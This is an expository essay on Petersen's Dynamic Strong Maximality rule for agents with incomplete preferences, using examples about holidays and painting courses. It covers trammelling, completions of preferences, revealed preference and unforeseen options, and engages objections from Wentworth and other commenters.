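- **The agent knows the whole tree.** Suppose Kay wrongly believes that moving on in the sweetening tree leads only to the painting course. DSM then lets her take A, and she may later discover that she could have had A+. Petersen points out that somebody with complete preferences who was indifferent between A and B could make the same mistake.
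- **There are no chance events.** Petersen's version of certainty also excludes a case called Sequential Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, in which the predictor arranges the outcomes according to what the agent will do. He extends the consistency results to trees with chance under added conditions, one of which, for naive agents, is that an event's probability doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.
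- **Preferences are stable.** Suppose Kay comes to prefer A− to B after giving up A in the souring tree. Condition (a) then requires her to take A−, and she ends up worse off than if she had stayed put. A sophisticated Kay who saw this coming would keep A, and a resolute Kay could swap once and hold on to B.
- **Only final outcomes matter.** If Kay minds how she gets somewhere, the description of the prospect has to include it. In Abraham's case, the damaged trust counts as part of the outcome of turning back.
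- **The agent makes no slips.** It always takes a step that belongs to some permissible plan.

The last assumption matters because the second half of the proof works only if the agent can reach a member of M(r). Suppose there is also a longer painting course, B+, which Kay prefers to B but can't rank against any of the holidays. At the first choice she can take A, take B+, or move on to a choice between B and A−. She should never move on, because B is worse than B+ and A− is worse than A. But suppose she clicks the wrong button and moves on.

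Kay now has to choose between B and A−, each of which is worse than something she could have had. Both are strongly maximal among the remaining options, so condition (a) allows both. Condition (b) also allows both, because strong maximality excluded both at the first choice and so neither outranked the other. Kay may therefore take A−, which she had to refuse in the original souring tree. Proposition 2 no longer holds, since A− is permissible now and wasn't at the start.

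This is hard to blame on the gaps in her preferences. On any completion of those preferences, B and A− are both worse than the best option at the first choice, so someone with complete preferences who made the same mistake would also lose.

DSM also stops the slip from leading to further losses. Suppose Kay passes up A+ and B+ by mistake and lands at the start of the souring tree, with A, B and A− still available. Condition (b) lets her keep A or swap it for B. If she swaps, it excludes A− at the next choice, because B outranked A− at the point where she landed. The proof of Proposition 2 also works with that point in place of r, so if she makes no more slips, she will end up with an option that is strongly maximal among those still available after the slip.

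## Which gaps stay open in a fully known decision tree

At the end of the souring tree, DSM requires Kay to choose the painting course (B) over the five-day holiday (A−), although she has no preference between them. Whether this counts as trammelling depends on the definition.

### Permissible, mandatory and chosen

Petersen defines trammelling as the shrinking of the set of permissible options through repeated choice. An option is permissible if it is in the set the rule selects, and mandatory if it is the only member. The agent then chooses one of the permissible options. Bradley, from whom Petersen takes the distinction, says that preferences can explain why somebody passed over an option she ranked lower, but usually not why she chose one permissible option over another. To explain that, we have to look at other things, such as how the choice was framed, which option stood out, or a social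 norm.

If Kay chose the course over the six-day holiday (A) every summer for ten years, she would not be trammelled as long as the holiday was still permissible. She might just have a habit. If the holiday stopped being permissible in a year when she would have chosen the course anyway, she would be trammelled, but nobody watching her could tell.

If several options are permissible, Petersen suggests using the small-improvement test to tell indifference from a preferential gap. If Kay may take A or B, and may still take B when the seven-day holiday (A+) replaces A, she was not indifferent between A and B.

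The definition doesn't say what we should compare the shrunken set with. Kay loses options at every step simply by moving through the tree, and nobody would call that trammelling. There are two more useful comparisons:

- **The start of the tree.** Of the prospects still available, which ones were permissible at the first choice?
- **A fresh choice.** Which ones would be permissible if the agent faced the remaining prospects with no history?

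Petersen compares what is permissible at a later choice with what was permissible at the start. At the second choice of the souring tree, B and A− remain. Of these, only B was permissible at the start and only B is permissible now, so by Petersen's comparison the permissible set has not shrunk. In a fresh choice between B and A−, Kay could take either. Compared with that fresh choice, the permissible set has shrunk from two prospects to one.

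### Petersen's two examples

Petersen and Eric Chen co-wrote the part of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* on known trees. In their Example 1, an agent that can't compare A and B has to choose between them and takes A. Does it now have to take A whenever it faces the same choice again?

They answer that it doesn't, and that it is unclear what such a constraint would mean formally. If the agent will face A and B again, those later choices are part of the tree, and every plan still ends in A or B. Neither is better than the other, and DSM restricts only the final outcome, so every plan is permissible. Kay could book the holiday in March, switch to the course in April and switch back in May.

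This assumes that only the last booking counts. If Kay keeps what she picks each time, the end points are packages, and Petersen models such cases by making each prospect a pair. Suppose she chooses between A+ and B this summer, and between A and a longer course (B+) next summer. Suppose also that she prefers one package to another if she can match up their contents so that each item in the first is at least as good as its counterpart and at least one is better. Then B followed by A is worse than A+ followed by B+, so DSM excludes it. If she takes the course this summer, she has to take the longer course next summer, even though she has no preference between B+ and A on their own. If the choice were between A and B in both summers, she would not prefer any package to another, and she could choose either option each time.

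In Example 2, the agent can take A+ or move on to a choice between A and B. It prefers A+ to A and can't compare B with either. If it moves on, it has to take B, because A is worse than the A+ it could have had. Someone who watched only this last choice, over many such trees, would see the agent take B every time.

Petersen and Chen grant that the agent is now on a path that fits only one completion of its preferences, so we can use that completion to predict what it will do. (If we count ties, there are two, since B could rank above A+ or level with it. Both put B above A, so the prediction is the same.) But they deny that the agent has been trammelled. A was never permissible in a tree that also contained A+, so we knew before the agent moved that it wouldn't end up with A, and declining A+ didn't change this.

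The agent is like a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in different directions. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict which it will reach. This is no cause for concern, because the mule picked arbitrarily, as we wanted.

The mule shows that predictable behaviour doesn't imply a missing gap. Both the hay and the water are permissible, and the mule would break no rule if it turned round halfway. We predict its behaviour from what it has chosen, whereas in Example 2 we can predict that the agent will take B because B is mandatory. The comparison would be closer if there were a smaller bale beside the water. A mule following DSM could walk to the water and drink, but it couldn't walk there and eat the smaller bale, even if it had no preference between that bale and the water.

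If somebody presents the agent with a new tree after it has reached an end point, Petersen and Chen treat the further choices as a continuation of the old tree. Under certainty, the agent knew about those choices from the beginning, so the same reasoning applies. If it didn't know about them, it didn't know the whole tree, and the case falls outside the assumption of certainty.

A commenter under the post raised the reverse of Example 2. The agent starts with A and may swap it for B, then B for A+. DSM requires the first swap, though the agent has no preference between A and B. Petersen replied that the agent may end up with either A+ or B, and that neither has become mandatory. The commenter answered that the first step is still forced. Both are right, since DSM leaves the gap between A+ and B open but settles the one between A and B in favour of B. The option that settles this gap is still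 available to the agent in the commenter's tree, whereas in Example 2 the agent has already passed it up.

### The exact rule

A prospect is undominated if the agent strictly prefers nothing else in the whole tree to it. If the agent's preferences are transitive, then at any point it can reach by permissible steps, DSM permits exactly the undominated prospects that are still available.

This follows from the argument for Proposition 2, because strong maximality excludes only dominated prospects when preferences are transitive.

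Let X be the set of prospects in the whole tree and X(n) the set still available at point n. Let U be the set of all x in X such that no y in X satisfies y ≻ x. The permissible prospects at n are those in both U and X(n). This agrees with Petersen's Corollary 1 at the end of the tree, since the agent can reach every member of U and nothing else.

Now take any two prospects x and y in the tree between which the agent has a preferential gap.

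- If both are undominated, the gap stays open. Wherever the agent can still get either one, it may head for either.
- If only x is undominated, DSM settles the gap in favour of x. When x and y are the only prospects left, x is mandatory.
- If neither is undominated, neither is ever permissible. The agent also never has to choose between just these two, because permissible steps always keep some undominated prospect within reach.

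The shape of the tree does not affect U. The same prospects remain undominated if we reorder the choices, split one choice into ten, or let the agent reverse its decisions any number of times. A single choice from a list of all the prospects would permit the same outcomes. This is the best support for Petersen's claim that repetition by itself closes no gaps.

What does matter is which prospects are in the tree. Suppose we add a new prospect z. If the agent prefers something already in the tree to z, then U stays the same, because by transitivity that better prospect also beats everything z beats. Otherwise z joins U and removes from it whatever it beats. The gap between A and B, for example, can go several ways:

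| Prospects in the tree | Undominated | Gap between A and B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, B | A, B | stays open |
| A, B, A+ | B, A+ | DSM settles it for B |
| A, B, B+ | A, B+ | DSM settles it for A |
| A, B, A+, B+ | A+, B+ | neither is permissible |

Kay's preferences are the same in all four trees. If we took her behaviour in the second tree as evidence that she prefers B to A, we would make the wrong prediction in the third.

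In some trees, no gap stays open. If the tree includes a whole summer at the beach, and Kay prefers this to every other prospect, then it is the only undominated prospect and she has to take it. She still has all her gaps between the shorter holidays and the courses, but none of those prospects is permissible.

Wentworth suggested that anyone using a small decision tree tacitly assumes that many trades will never be on offer, and that counterexamples built on such trees would matter much less in a larger world. Petersen replied that his results do not depend on the tree's size or complexity. The rule does apply to a tree of any finite size, but a larger world usually contains more prospects as well as more choices, and a single new prospect can settle a gap that was open before.

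### A tree with nine prospects

A larger example shows how many gaps of each sort to expect. Suppose Kay can choose among three beach holidays (A+ ≻ A ≻ A−), three painting courses (B+ ≻ B ≻ B−) and three walking tours (C+ ≻ C ≻ C−). She ranks the options within each group but can't compare any option with one from another group. Petersen calls each such group a comparability class, a set of prospects that are all comparable with one another and with nothing outside the set. All nine options are in the tree from the start.

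There are 36 pairs of prospects. In 9 of them both members come from the same class, so Kay has a strict preference. The other 27 are preferential gaps, 9 for each pair of classes. The undominated prospects are A+, B+ and C+. For holidays and courses, the exact rule gives the following results:

| | B+ | B | B− |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A+** | open | settled for A+ | settled for A+ |
| **A** | settled for B+ | neither permissible | neither permissible |
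| **A−** | settled for B+ | neither permissible | neither permissible |

Of the nine gaps between these two classes, one stays open, DSM settles four in favour of the best member of a class, and four are between prospects that Kay may never take. The other two pairs of classes have the same pattern, so in total 3 of the 27 gaps stay open, DSM settles 12, and the other 12 are between impermissible prospects.

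Suppose Kay first chooses between two branches. The left branch leads to a choice among A+, A, B and C−. The right branch leads to a choice among the other five, A−, B+, B−, C+ and C. Each branch contains at least one undominated prospect, so she may take either.

If she goes left, she has to take A+. In a fresh choice among the same four prospects, she could also have taken B or C−, since nothing in that branch is better than either. B is now impermissible because B+ was available in the right branch, and C− is impermissible because C and C+ were. If she goes right, she may take B+ or C+. In a fresh choice she could also have taken A−, but it is now impermissible because of the holidays in the left branch.

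If a third branch led only to second copies of A, B and C, Kay could not enter it. She has no preference among the three copies, but each is worse than something she could get elsewhere.

The share of gaps that stay open depends on how finely Kay ranks the prospects within each class. If each class has m strictly ranked prospects, there are m² gaps between any two classes. One of these stays open, DSM settles 2(m − 1), and the other (m − 1)² are between two impermissible prospects. So the share that stays open is 1/m², however many classes there are. With three classes of ten, 3 of the 300 gaps stay open, DSM settles 54, and 243 are between impermissible prospects.

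DSM closes 99 per cent of the gaps in the larger tree, but that figure overstates how much freedom Kay loses. Most of those gaps are between prospects that no sensible agent would take when better ones were on offer. She can still choose freely among the best holiday, the best course and the best tour, just as she could with nine prospects. The share does matter if we need a gap between two particular prospects to stay open and one of them isn't the best of its kind.

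### Why no safe rule can leave more gaps open

If Kay's preferences are transitive, a more lenient rule that left any of the 12 settled gaps open would let her end up with something worse than she could have had.

No opportunistic rule allows more end points than DSM, as we have already seen, and the same limit applies at every point along the way. If an opportunistic rule lets the agent reach some point n and head for x from there, the agent may end up with x. So x must be undominated, and DSM also permits heading for x from n.

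In the souring tree, a rule could still permit both B and A− at the second choice if it required Kay to keep A at the first. She would never end up with A− because she would never reach the second choice. But this rule closes the gap between A and B at the first choice, which Kay does face, in order to leave open one that she never reaches. DSM permits both A and B at the start and closes only the later gap.

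Rules less permissive than DSM can be just as safe from money pumps. Kay could adopt one of her seven completions before she starts and always take the prospect it ranks highest. She would never end up with a dominated prospect, but this would close all her gaps unless the completion made some prospects equally good. Safety from money pumps therefore limits how many gaps Kay can keep without requiring her to keep any, and DSM lets her keep as many as that limit allows.

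The argument depends on transitive preferences. For Bradley's teacher, DSM permits only Ann when all three students are in the tree, because Carol ties with Bob, who ranks below Ann. But the teacher ranks nobody above Carol. A rule requiring the teacher to identify the maximal end points at the start and keep to them would also permit Carol, and by Petersen's definition the teacher would pass up no sure gain by choosing her. So for some agents with intransitive preferences, DSM closes a gap that could safely stay open.

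Petersen's journal article, which does assume transitivity, characterises what its abstract on PhilPeople calls "the most permissive preference-based choice rule" for agents with gaps. According to the abstract, two widely held views may conflict, namely that rationality does not require complete preferences and that it does require consistency over time. The abstract also notes that this conflict can arise in mundane decisions where the agent's preferences never change. The souring tree is an example of such a decision.

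One way to understand "preference-based" is through Bradley's minimal condition that an agent never chooses y from a set containing some x that it strictly prefers to y. The most permissive rule for single choices that meets this condition is maximality, which excludes only dominated options. If we apply maximality to all the end points of a known tree and require the agent to reach one that it permits, we get the exact rule above. So if the article's rule also keeps the agent from ending up with a dominated prospect, it can't permit more outcomes than DSM does in a tree without chance.

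### A theorem and an interpretation

Petersen says that his case against trammelling in known trees is a conceptual argument, not a formal result, and that readers should evaluate it accordingly. A commenter asked whether this meant he had no proof either way for agents that are certain about their tree, then noticed that the post confirmed it. Petersen replied that he treats certainty as a special case of uncertainty, and pointed to a passage inviting sceptical readers to apply his later results about unforeseen options to known trees as well.

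Much of the case follows from a theorem, so the modest label is a little misleading. Proposition 2 rules out trammelling under certainty if we compare what is permissible now with what was permissible at the start. The claim that this is the right comparison is conceptual.

No proof can settle which comparison should define trammelling. Someone who prefers the comparison with a fresh choice can accept the exact rule and still say that DSM trammels Kay whenever it makes her refuse B or C− in the left branch of the nine-prospect tree. Wentworth's objection that the completion has merely moved to the start of the tree also applies to the definition rather than the proofs.

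The open gaps, at least, are the same whether we compare Kay's situation with the start of the tree or with a fresh choice. A prospect that is undominated in the whole tree is also undominated among the prospects that remain, so she could take it in a fresh choice too. If she reaches a point where both B+ and C+ are available, she may take either one.

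## Whether the agent could be described as having complete preferences

Wentworth's main objection to Petersen's account of known trees is that DSM just "frontloads all the trammelling". In the comments under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, he describes a DSM agent as picking one of several permissible plans at time zero, and from then on acting as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. He doesn't think it matters that we may not know in advance which plan it will pick, because if an agent's preferences gradually became complete, we would call that completion even if we couldn't predict the final ranking.

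Petersen replied that the set of permissible prospects hasn't changed, so there is no trammelling to frontload. He added that a single choice doesn't reveal a ranking. Suppose Kay is offered the six-day holiday (A), the seven-day holiday (A+) and the painting course (B), and takes the course. This doesn't show that she prefers it to A+, since she might take A+ if offered the same three options again.

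Wentworth describes what the agent does in one run through a tree, and Petersen describes everything it might have done. If the agent's preferences are transitive, both can be right, because each run fits some completion of those preferences, though there may be no single completion that fits every run.

### Every run fits some completion

Let X be a finite set of prospects, and suppose the agent's preferences over X are transitive. Then a prospect x is undominated in X exactly when at least one completion of those preferences ranks nothing in X above x.

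Suppose first that some completion ranks nothing above x. If the agent strictly preferred some y to x, the completion would keep that preference and rank y above x. So x is undominated.

Now suppose that x is undominated. We can build a completion with x at the top:

1. Put x on the top level, along with everything the agent finds exactly as good as x.
2. Pick any prospect that is undominated among those left over. Put it on the next level, along with everything exactly as good.
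3. Repeat step 2 until nothing is left.

Step 2 is always possible, because a finite set with transitive preferences has at least one undominated member. The result ranks every pair, so we only need to check that it keeps the agent's existing preferences. If y ∼ z, then by transitivity anything exactly as good as one is exactly as good as the other, so they land on the same level. If y ≻ z, then y lands on a higher level than z. If it did not, y would still have been unplaced when we picked the prospect w for z's level. Since z ∼ w, transitivity gives y ≻ w, so w would have been dominated and we could not have picked it.

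A DSM agent that makes no slips always ends up with an undominated prospect. Some completion of its preferences ranks that prospect top, and an agent with that complete ranking could have taken the same path through the tree. So Wentworth is right about single runs. In the sweetening tree, for example, Kay may end up with A+ (the longer holiday) or B (the course). Of her seven completions, five rank A+ above B, one ranks B above A+, and one ranks them equal. Six are therefore consistent with a run that ends in A+, and two with a run that ends in B.

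It is less clear that the agent settles all its choices at time zero. A resolute agent does, but a naive Kay may switch from the holiday to the course partway through, so we may not know which completions of her preferences are consistent with her choices until she has made them all.

The theorem also requires transitivity. The teacher in the earlier example ranks Dora above Emil and Emil above Fay, but has no preference between Dora and Fay. If only Dora and Fay are eligible for a prize, strong maximality lets the teacher give it to Fay. Every completion has to rank Dora above Fay, so none explains this choice.

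### One tree may not reveal any gaps

For agents with transitive preferences, we can strengthen Wentworth's point. In any one decision tree, a single completion of the agent's preferences can match everything DSM permits, as long as the agent makes no mistakes.

A complete ranking can have all the undominated prospects on the top level as equals, everything that is undominated among the rest on the next level, and so on. This keeps the agent's existing preferences for the same reasons as before. An agent with this ranking may head for any undominated prospect still available, and for nothing else, which is exactly what DSM allows.

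In the tree with nine prospects, the ranking is A+ ∼ B+ ∼ C+, then A ∼ B ∼ C, then A− ∼ B− ∼ C−. Kay has 27 preferential gaps in that tree, while an agent with this ranking has none. Someone who knew which options were permissible at every choice the two agents could reach still could not tell them apart.

Petersen concludes that the behaviour his rule produces is "not representable as the agent having implicitly completed its preferences". This conclusion is too strong if we look at only one tree and treat its prospects as having no internal structure.

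Kay's gaps can still show up in one tree if she makes a mistake. Suppose she can take A+, take the longer course (B+), or enter one of two side branches. One branch offers a choice between A and B, and the other a choice between the five-day holiday (A−) and B. She should enter neither, but if she enters one by accident, DSM permits either option there, as it did when she clicked the wrong button. A complete ranking that allowed the same choices would need A ∼ B and A− ∼ B, which would make A and A− equally good, but Kay prefers A.

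### Two menus that no completion fits

When a commenter asked for a case in which complete preferences couldn't represent the agent, Petersen compared a menu of A+, A and B with a menu of A+, B and B+. Kay prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, and can't compare any holiday with any course.

| Preferences | Permissible from A+, A, B | Permissible from A+, B, B+ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kay's own | A+, B | A+, B+ |
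| Completion with A+ ∼ B | A+, B | B+ |
| Completion with A+ ∼ B+ | A+ | A+, B+ |

No completion of Kay's preferences fits what Kay may choose from both menus. To fit the menu with two holidays and one course, a completion has to make A+ and B equally good. B+ is better than B, so it is then also better than A+, and the completion would wrongly require Kay to take B+ from the menu with two courses. To fit the menu with two courses, a completion has to make A+ and B+ equally good. B is then worse than A+, so the completion wrongly rules out B in the menu with two holidays. Of the thirteen completions of Kay's preferences over the four prospects, one fits the menu with two holidays and three others fit the menu with two courses.

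Economists' general test for such cases is the weak axiom of revealed preference. Suppose an agent may choose x from some menu that contains y. The axiom requires that whenever x and y are both available and the agent may choose y, it may also choose x. *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (2023) describes the basic result that an agent's permissible choices satisfy this axiom if and only if they come from a complete and transitive ranking. Kay violates the axiom because she may choose B when A+ is available, but when B+ is available too, she may choose A+ and not B. This is the failure of set expansion that made condition (b) necessary.

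Kay's choices from the two menus violate the axiom, but they still come from an incomplete preference, since she may always take any option that isn't worse than another on the menu. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, replaced the axiom with a weaker one and built a theory of choice on it. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) calls the weaker axiom a "non-inferiority axiom" and notes that it allows choices to come from an incomplete preference.

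The commenter asked whether Petersen meant that Kay faces the two menus in sequence. Petersen replied that "next" need not refer to time, because the aim is to predict what she would choose in any decision problem. Under certainty, if Kay were going to face both menus, they would belong to a single decision tree, so the comparison is between two situations she might have been in.

DSM differs from real completion. *Incomplete Preferences and Learning over a Finite Choice Set* (Abul Naga and Papi, 2019) models a person who gradually learns to rank more pairs of options while keeping all earlier preferences. After finitely many steps, the person arrives at one of finitely many complete orderings and would use it in any later decision. Kay's preferences never change, and after a run that fits one completion, in another tree she could make a choice that only a different completion explains.

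### Two choices that both count

Petersen also gave an example with two choices in the same tree. Suppose Kay chooses between A and B+ this summer, then between A+ and B next summer, and gets what she picks both times. The end points are now the pairs (A, A+), (A, B), (B+, A+) and (B+, B).

If Kay compares packages by matching up their contents, as before, three of the four pairs are undominated.

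- **(A, A+)** contains two holidays. Only another pair of holidays could beat it, and there isn't one.
- **(B+, B)** contains two courses, and no other pair does.
- **(B+, A+)** contains the best course and the best holiday, so nothing beats it.
- **(A, B)** is worse than (B+, A+), because B+ is better than B and A+ is better than A.

The last comparison works only if the order within a pair doesn't matter, because it matches this summer's course with next summer's. If Kay compared the pairs summer by summer, she would be comparing B+ with A and A+ with B. She has no preference in either case, so (A, B) would be undominated too.

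Suppose we try to explain Kay's permissible choices with a complete ranking of the individual holidays and courses. Petersen considers ranking A and B+ as equally good. Since B+ is better than B, both A and A+ would then be better than B. The pair (B+, B) would therefore be worse than (A, A+), but Kay may choose it.

No other complete ranking of the items works either. An agent with such a ranking takes a best item each summer, regardless of what it takes in the other, so one, two or all four of the pairs are permissible, depending on ties, but never exactly three. Summer-by-summer comparison doesn't help, because all four pairs would be permissible only if A ∼ B+ and A+ ∼ B. Since B+ ≻ B, A would then be better than A+.

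Petersen's example rules out a complete ranking of the items, but not of the pairs. A complete ranking of the pairs can put the three undominated ones tied at the top and (A, B) below them. An agent with this ranking doesn't care whether it gets A or B+ this summer if it will get A+ next summer, but prefers B+ if it will get B next summer. Many people have preferences like this, in which the value of one thing depends on what else they have. The commenter had already pointed out that the usual argument for expected utility theory applies to preferences over final outcomes, which here are the pairs.

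The example also gives Wentworth some support. Each of the three permissible pairs, taken alone, fits some complete ranking of the items. For instance, somebody who ranked every holiday above every course would choose (A, A+). The excluded pair (A, B) fits no complete ranking, because an agent choosing it would need A ≿ B+ and B ≿ A+, which gives the cycle A ≿ B+ ≻ B ≿ A+ ≻ A.

The same is true of longer series. Suppose Kay knows a series of menus in advance, keeps one item from each, and compares the resulting packages by matching up their items. If no single completion of her ranking of the items fits all her picks, then her picks and preferences form a cycle. She picked x₁ over y₁, she finds y₁ at least as good as x₂, she picked x₂ over y₂, and so on back to x₁, with at least one of the preferences strict. If she had taken each y instead of the corresponding x, she would have a package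 she strictly prefers, so DSM excludes the picks she made.

So an agent with full foresight makes a series of picks that fit one complete ranking, although nobody may be able to say in advance which one. In the previous example, if Kay knew she would face the two menus and keep an item from each, she could not take both B from the menu with two holidays and A+ from the menu with two courses, because A+ followed by B+ is better.

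### Building the complete agent instead

In autumn 2024, the commenter who had asked for an example accepted that incomplete preferences help us predict what an agent will do. But Petersen had said that one can always rationalise a decision in different ways after the fact. The commenter replied that if complete preferences could have produced the same behaviour, we might as well build the agent that has them.

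The theorem about single runs supports the premise, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The theorem guarantees a completion for each run, but the completion may differ between runs, and a designer has to choose one before knowing which trees the agent will face. If the agent should be free to take A+ or B from one of Petersen's menus and A+ or B+ from the other, none of the thirteen completions permits all of those choices.

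The designer could have the agent draw a completion at random at the start of each tree and follow it. If every completion had some chance of being drawn, the theorem implies that the agent could end up with any undominated prospect but no dominated one, just as under DSM. But an agent that draws a new ranking for every tree doesn't have one set of complete preferences, so this procedure is better described as a way of implementing DSM.

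The commenter's argument works if the designer only wants the agent to avoid dominated outcomes. Any completion of the agent's preferences is enough for that, so the designer can ignore what else the agent might have been free to do. The designer needs the preferential gaps only if this freedom is part of the goal, as it is in Thornley's shutdown proposal.

Another commenter had argued more broadly in October 2023 that for any interesting and capable agent with incomplete preferences, a similarly powerful agent with complete preferences is possible and will often be simpler and more natural. Anyone able to build an agent that follows DSM could build one with complete preferences at least as easily, and that agent wouldn't need a special rule.

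Under certainty, such an agent exists. As we saw, an agent that follows any one completion from the start never ends up with a dominated prospect, so by that standard it is as capable as one using DSM.

The claim about simplicity also has some merit. Condition (b) never makes a difference to an agent with complete and transitive preferences, so that agent can ignore the options it has passed up. Kay has to remember them, or at least remember which end points were undominated at the start. Kay's preferences also take slightly more information to store. A complete ranking of nine prospects needs only one number for each, while Kay's preferences in the nine-prospect tree also need a label marking each prospect as a holiday, a course or a tour.

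But the argument doesn't show that an agent with gaps in its preferences would turn into the complete one. There are 1,680 ways to complete Kay's ranking of the nine prospects, even excluding ties, and nothing in her preferences favours one over another. Replacing her preferences with one of these rankings wouldn't get her anything in the nine-prospect tree that she prefers to what DSM already allows. She might have other reasons to replace them, such as saving memory, but the model leaves out such considerations. The commenter also granted that a DSM agent could be worth building if we needed one with unusual preferences.

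### Looking for gaps in observed choices

Later in the same discussion, Wentworth restated his concern in terms of revealed preferences, the preferences we can infer from what an agent does. An agent using DSM starts with one set of preferences, but its behaviour may reveal another. He asked whether the revealed preferences would have gaps. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* draws a similar distinction. Gaps are natural to expect if preferences are psychological states, but less natural if preferences are whatever choices reveal.

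Petersen replied that a few choices usually reveal very little. If Kay takes A when she could have had B, she may prefer A, be indifferent, or have a gap. Behaviour may show that there is a gap, rule one out, or do neither. For example, somebody who always saw Kay keep A in the souring tree would learn only that she doesn't prefer B or A− to A.

Two observed choices can be enough to reveal a preferential gap. Suppose that in separate decision problems Kay takes B from the menu of A+, A and B, and A+ from the menu of A+, B and B+. If her preferences were complete, her choice of B would mean that B ≿ A+. Since B+ ≻ B, it would follow that B+ ≻ A+, and she would not have taken A+ from the other menu.

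This inference works only if the observer already knows that Kay prefers B+ to B. Otherwise, she might be indifferent between all the options, a complete ranking that fits any choices. The two menus must also be separate problems, because DSM excludes this combination of choices if Kay treats them as parts of one series and keeps what she picks. An experimenter would therefore have to restart her between trials or use two copies of her.

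It is harder to tell whether an agent's preferences are complete when the analyst can't choose the menus. In *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, Cajueiro and Ribeiro (2025) find that in this setting, without completeness, testing whether choices fit the model is computationally hard and may even require infinitely many observations. They also develop practical tools for cases where the analyst sees only some of the choices a person would be willing to make, and use them to compare the complete and incomplete models on data from three existing experiments.

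One difficulty arises even if the analyst knows exactly which options are permissible in each menu. A rejected option is worse than every permissible one if preferences are complete, but if they are incomplete and transitive, it only has to be worse than one of them, and the analyst doesn't know which. With five menus, each containing three permissible options and one rejected one, there are 3⁵ = 243 ways to choose which permissible option is preferred to the rejected one in each menu, and some of these combinations may involve contradictions between menus.

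In practice, the analyst rarely knows which options are permissible. *Identifying Choice Correspondences* tests a method of finding out by giving people an incentive to select more than one option. In an experiment with four paid tasks, the method identified everything a subject would accept from each menu for 18 per cent of subjects, and gave upper and lower bounds for another 40 per cent. Allowing for incomplete preferences explained no more of the subjects' choice patterns than the classical model did. This is weak evidence against preferential gaps in general, since people may have no trouble comparing four paid tasks.

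*Ever since Ellsberg* reports that people's choices under uncertainty depart from both completeness and transitivity in the same data. It notes that a model that drops both assumptions is coherent in principle, but that nobody has yet tested one against data. If people's preferences aren't transitive, we can't use the completion theorem to interpret their choices.

Even unlimited data from ideal experiments might not reveal a gap in an agent's preferences if the agent habitually chooses one kind of option. Suppose Kay always takes a holiday when both a holiday and a course are permissible. She takes A+ from both of Petersen's menus, and in every other tree she chooses as someone who ranked all holidays above all courses would. Courses remain permissible for her whenever they are undominated, but her choices don't reveal the gap.

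This works for any habit that follows one of her completions. The top prospect in the completion is always undominated, so DSM always allows her to take it. But not every consistent habit hides the gaps. Suppose Kay settles such cases with a fixed list that has B first, then A+, then B+. From the menu of A+, A and B, she takes B. From the menu of A+, B and B+, DSM rules out B, so she takes the next option on her list, A+. These are the two choices that no completion can explain. She makes them because her list puts B above B+, which conflicts with her existing preference for B+ over B.

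## Bounds on completion when unforeseen options appear

Suppose Kay can book the seven-day holiday (A+) or the painting course (B), and as far as she knows this is the only choice she will face. She books the course. A week later, when the seven-day holiday has sold out, the travel agent offers to exchange the course for the six-day holiday (A).

Petersen calls this kind of discovery "awareness growth". An apparent end point turns out to be a further choice, to which the agent had assigned no probability. The trees in this section still contain no chance events.

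In a known tree, Petersen's case against trammelling relies on the initial choice of plan. If Kay had known about the exchange, DSM would have excluded A at the outset. According to *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, even if Kay had only thought the call possible, she would have had to plan for it, and so would still have had to compare A with A+.

Because she didn't foresee the call, she faced two separate problems, first A+ or B and then A or B. Both options are permissible in each problem taken alone. If she reliably keeps the course in the second, her original plan can't explain why, and Petersen accepts that this could count as trammelling.

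We also can't use one of the two comparisons that defined trammelling earlier. A wasn't in the tree at the start, so we can't ask whether it was permissible then. We can still ask whether Kay could have taken it in a fresh choice between A and B.

### Petersen's classification of cases

Petersen sorts decision problems by what the agent knows about the decision tree's shape and whether the tree contains chance events. When the agent is unaware of part of the tree, Petersen also considers whether discovering that part adds new prospects.

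| What the agent knows | Choices only | Chance events too |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole tree | no trammelling | no trammelling |
| Probabilities for each possible tree | no trammelling | no trammelling |
| Unaware of part of it, no new prospects | no trammelling (proved) | left for later work |
| Unaware of part of it, new prospects | some trammelling, with a bound (proved) | left for later work |

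The first row relies on his conceptual argument. The second does too, because an agent that assigns a probability to each possible tree in effect faces one known tree whose shape is determined by chance. He gives no proof for the two cells that combine unawareness with chance events, though he suspects that his main conclusions would hold there.

He doesn't offer a full theory of choice under unawareness either, and remarks that nobody has a satisfactory one even for agents with complete preferences. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø have worked on parts of the problem, publishing a choice-based theory of growing awareness in 2013 and a theory of people who are aware that they are unaware of something in 2017. Petersen's agent is simpler, since it never suspects that its tree is incomplete.

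His model also assumes that the agent's preferences already cover every prospect it might discover. When the travel agent rings, Kay learns that she can have A, but she already knows how she ranks it, and the call doesn't change her other rankings. In all his examples, the agent can also keep what it has.

### Discoveries that bring no new prospects

Suppose Kay's first tree contains A+, A and B. She heads for A+ and, on reaching it, discovers that she can keep it or go on to choose between A and B. She could have had A+ or B at the start, and she may still take either.

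Petersen's Proposition 7 generalises this. If a discovery brings no new prospects, the agent may still choose freely among the previously permissible prospects that remain reachable. To prove this, let X be the set of prospects in the first tree and X′ the set the agent can reach after the discovery. Because the discovery adds no prospects, X′ is a subset of X. By set contraction, any two members of X′ that were permissible in X are still strongly maximal in X′. Strong maximality allowed both earlier, so neither outranked the other, and the agent may choose either.

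The proof shows that permissible prospects remain permissible, but not that impermissible ones remain impermissible. Suppose Kay had headed for B instead and discovered that she could keep it or take A. If she treated this as the start of a new tree, DSM would permit A, although she could have had A+. To avoid this loss, she must keep counting A+ among her past options.

If she does, she has to keep the course, as in the opening example. In both cases she has passed up A+, holds B and must refuse A. The only difference is whether she knew about A when she booked. By Petersen's comparison with the start, she is trammelled if she didn't know and untrammelled if she did, though she behaves the same way in both cases.

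### Global-DSM

To carry past options across a discovery, Petersen extends his rule. The grand tree is the first tree with the newly discovered tree attached at the point where the agent made the discovery. Under Global-DSM, a plan is permissible after the discovery when

- (i) DSM permits it within the new tree, and
- (ii) no other plan that satisfies (i) was more choiceworthy at the start of the grand tree.

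As before, one plan was more choiceworthy than another if strong maximality permitted the first and excluded the second.

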